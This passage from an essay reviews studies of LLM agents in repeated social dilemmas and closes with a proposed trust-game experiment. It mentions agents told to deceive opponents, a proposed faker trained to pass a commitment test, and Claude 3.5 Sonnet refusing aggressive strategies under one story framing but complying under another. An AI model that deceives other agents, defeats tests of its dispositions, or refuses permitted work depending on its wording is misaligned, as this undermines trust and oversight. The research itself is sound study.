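The aggressive strategies earned less than the cooperative ones against every type of opponent, so a cold maximizer would pick a cooperative strategy. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, these payoffs give the aggressive agents an average of 1.32 and the cooperative ones 2.19. The cooperators in this experiment therefore beat agents that defect even when defecting lowers their own score, which are much easier to beat than cold maximizers.

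ChatGPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies with the default prompt. These scored 1.81 against each other, while a cooperative strategy scored 1.55 against them. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, agents with each of the three attitudes average about 1.94, which explains why aggression took over almost exactly as often as expected by chance. In a balanced population, aggressive agents average 2.08 and cooperative ones 2.47.

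Aggressive strategies did better under the refine prompt, which had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticize and rewrite them. They earned 2.43 from each other instead of 1.00, and from a starting share of 67%, they took over in 59% of runs instead of 12%. But they also became much less aggressive. The gap between the cooperation rates of the cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

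Zúñiga Bolívar sees a danger in this, because a technique meant to improve strategies also makes aggression more viable. But a population that "ended aggressive" after the rewriting earned most of what full cooperation would have brought. The rewriting seems to have made the strategies more like a cold maximizer, which in a long game would cooperate with anyone who would retaliate.

### Groups too large for retaliation

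*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a later study led by Willis, reached a much gloomier result. Six models wrote strategies for its 512 imitating users, under an instruction to be either "exploitative" or "collective". The users were evenly split at the start among the 12 combinations of model and instruction, so half had chosen exploitation.

The users' agents played three games in groups of 4 or 64, and each version ran 100 times. In groups of 64, an exploitative combination led in every run of all three games, nearly always the one with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose exploitative strategies defected very consistently. In groups of 4, exploitative combinations led in every run of two games, and collective ones led in every run of the third, in which agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. No combination in groups of 4 reached three quarters of the users, so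 the leaders had not driven out the rest.

One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. Each player ends up with 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A contributor gets back 0.5 points from its own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

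Withdrawing cooperation is also a poor way to punish a cheat in a large group, because it hurts everyone, and in the group of 64 it takes only 0.03 points from each member. Cooperators are less likely to end up together in a large group, too. If half the users choose the collective instruction, about one in 16 groups of 4 will by chance contain only such users, but a group of 64 practically never will. In the shared-resource game, all-collective groups earned far more than others, so users copied them.

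An agent that keeps its point in a large group also behaves much as a cold maximizer would, unlike the aggressive strategies in the two-player game. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the difference, but much of it could be because agents in a large group can't retaliate against a specific opponent.

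The study's abstract also reports that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first. This may be partly because newer models follow instructions more closely. In the shared-resource game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini did almost as badly as possible unless most of their members had the collective instruction. Groups using the older Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b did better, but Mistral 7b wrote nearly the same strategies under both instructions. A model that fails to follow an instruction to exploit others does less damage, but that failure is little evidence of a commitment to cooperate.

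### Models told to score as high as they can

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave every model the same instruction, to maximize its total score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the differences in play came from the models and not from the prompts. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents, two each of 12 types. Ten types were hand-written programs such as tit for tat, and two were language models from Google and OpenAI. Over five phases, types that scored well became more common.

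Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With a 10% chance, a cold maximizer should cooperate with a partner that retaliates, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated in more than 85% of their moves. With a 75% chance, a cold maximizer should defect, because another round is too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, even with a partner that never forgives a defection. In those matches, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%.

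| Type | Agents at the start | Fifth phase, 10% chance of ending | Fifth phase, 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bayesian program | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the likeliest one. This made it the closest thing to a cold maximizer in the long matches, where it spread the most. It died out in the short matches, probably because it could learn very little about its opponent in one or two rounds. Suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, survived the short matches without calculating anything, because its fixed first move happened to suit them.

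GPT-4o mini's habit of cooperating therefore did it no harm when partners could retaliate, but was disastrous when the match would probably end before they could. The theory of repeated games predicts this, though the evidence is thin because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. In another tournament with long matches and older language models, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy grew from two agents to six and the grim retaliator grew to five, while the Bayesian program reached only three. When the chance of a match ending was 25%, the population with the newer models did not change.

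A cooperative disposition also had little chance to help an agent in these tournaments, because agents could not choose their partners and knew nothing about an opponent before the first move. In Frank's model, honest people attract better partners by being reliable, but GPT-4o mini could not do this.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs that received the opponent's code before making a move, as in the theory of program equilibrium. They told some agents only to maximize their payoff. They told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, which makes these agents similar to Gauthier's constrained maximizers. They allowed a third group to deceive opponents wherever this helped.

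Each pair of agents wrote ten programs in turn, and before each rewrite they saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

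Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how the three types would spread under selection. In the Coin Game, the plain maximizers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did not take over. Populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

This experiment bears most directly on the dispute between cold maximizers and committed agents, because all three types of agent sought payoff but one accepted limits on how to get it. Agents with those limits could still succeed in the prisoner's dilemma, where a good cooperative program is short. In that game, the agents' programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complicated, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that it is harder to write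 a program that cooperates well on a grid. The plain maximizers may therefore have succeeded there as much because cooperation was hard to program as because they had no limits.

Visible code also does not guarantee that others can predict what an agent will do. In a separate test, models had to predict whether each of 239 hand-written strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time. In the games themselves, the agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they could rely on the history of play.

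Agents allowed to deceive gained little from it. They took some points from cooperative agents but did not earn substantially more than their opponents overall. These results come from ten runs per pairing with one model, and selection was calculated from those pairings rather than observed in an evolving mixed population.

### Habits that survive an instruction

Telling a model to maximize its payoff does not make it a cold maximizer. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a probability they know in advance.

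If that probability is zero, paying in loses money and protects nobody, so neither caution nor kindness can justify it, but four of the five models still paid in. Huynh and colleagues then told the models, in a plainer prompt, that only the player's own final cash mattered.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, told only cash matters | Paid at 10% risk, told only cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|
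| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 |

At a 10% risk, a player in a group that pays nothing expects to end with 36 units, while a player in a group that pays equal shares ends with 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 when told that only their cash mattered. These two models and GPT-5.6 Luna seem to have been paying an equal share out of habit, although a very cautious player might also pay that much. With the original prompt, all three mostly answered correctly when asked separately which choice earned more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did.

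Huynh and colleagues also worked out which of these habits would spread if agents copied those who earned more. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. If it does this while the other five players each contribute 20 units in total, the pool reaches 118 units, 2 short of the target. Qwen3-235B has 22 units left and the others have 20, but with a 90% risk of losing them, their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2.0. If Qwen3-235B had contributed 2 more units, all six would have kept 20. Withholding those units lowers its expected payoff by 17.8 but leaves it ahead of the other five players.

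This is the same effect as in Schaffer's model of firms, and it weakens when agents compete with others outside their own group. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%, because groups that met the target earned much more than groups that missed it. These rankings changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models. But they cite a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, where prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

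Neither of the favoured models was calculating its best reply, and selection spread whichever habit happened to fit the population. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly 2 units a round regardless of the risk, and Qwen3-235B skipped the last contribution just as often whether or not the group needed it.

Some of these habits depend on details that should not matter to a maximizer. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a constant, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. Like counting in cents instead of euros, this leaves the most profitable strategy unchanged. Over 10,000 games with five models, changing the scale altered cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

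The same experiment suggests that experimenters cannot rely on an instruction alone to give an agent a disposition. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish than when described as cooperative. The prompts may have confused the models, since they presented the payoffs as penalties, but the Chinese and Arabic versions told the models to maximize a reward.

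Many of these habits probably come from human text and later training. Willis and colleagues found that strategies written under the neutral instruction cooperated almost as much as those written under the cooperative one, and they suspect that this comes from training models to follow human values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could share or hide their findings, but it complied when the story was about commercial engineers. The models also seemed to recognize the prisoner's dilemma behind such stories and applied game theory to it. When they write something like tit for tat, they may be repeating Axelrod's conclusion, in which case the strategy's success is not new evidence for that conclusion.

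These habits help predict how current AI agents will act when they interact. They are weaker evidence about which dispositions would last under competition, because a developer who found that a habit was losing money could train the next model without it.

### A design that would test the dispute

A better experiment would compare an agent that reliably takes the most profitable action with one that reliably keeps a commitment, in a game where others can respond to the difference. One suitable game is the trust game, in which the 3 euros a trustor sends become 6 for the trustee. The cold trustee could be a program that calculates its best move, or a model trained only to maximize its own earnings. The committed trustee could be a model trained to return 4 euros.

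Before the competition, the experimenters would have to check that both types of agent have the dispositions they appear to have. They could give each trustee the 6 euros in a single game that nobody else will hear about, because the two types should act differently there. They could also change the units, the wording and the language to find out whether a trained commitment is more stable than one written in a prompt.

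They would then vary how well trustors can tell the two types apart. The trustors should be simple programs that send money whenever they expect to gain, so that the habits of another language model do not affect the result. A trustor gains by sending only if the chance of getting 4 euros back is above 75%. Suppose trustors identify each trustee correctly 90% of the time and know how common each type is. The theory then makes definite predictions:

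| Committed trustees' share | Whom trustors should trust | Committed trustee earns | Cold trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 25% to 96% | Those who look committed | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Above 96% | Everyone | 2 | 6 |

A population that starts with half its trustees committed should therefore settle at about 96% committed, while one that starts with a tenth should change only by chance. If trustors could identify trustees only 70% of the time, they would trust no one in a population that was half committed. To separate selection from drift, the experimenters would need many runs and a control in which they copy agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

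Two additions to the experiment would cover the rest of the dispute. The first is a faker trained to pass the trustors' test for commitment, which would show whether the test stays 90% accurate once agents profit from defeating it. The second is a cold trustee that may publish binding code before the trustor decides. If it binds itself to return 4 euros and earns as much as the committed trustee, a good maximizer can get the benefits of commitment too. The experimenters should then add some trustors who send money but cannot read code, and see whether the cold trustee writes an exception for them.
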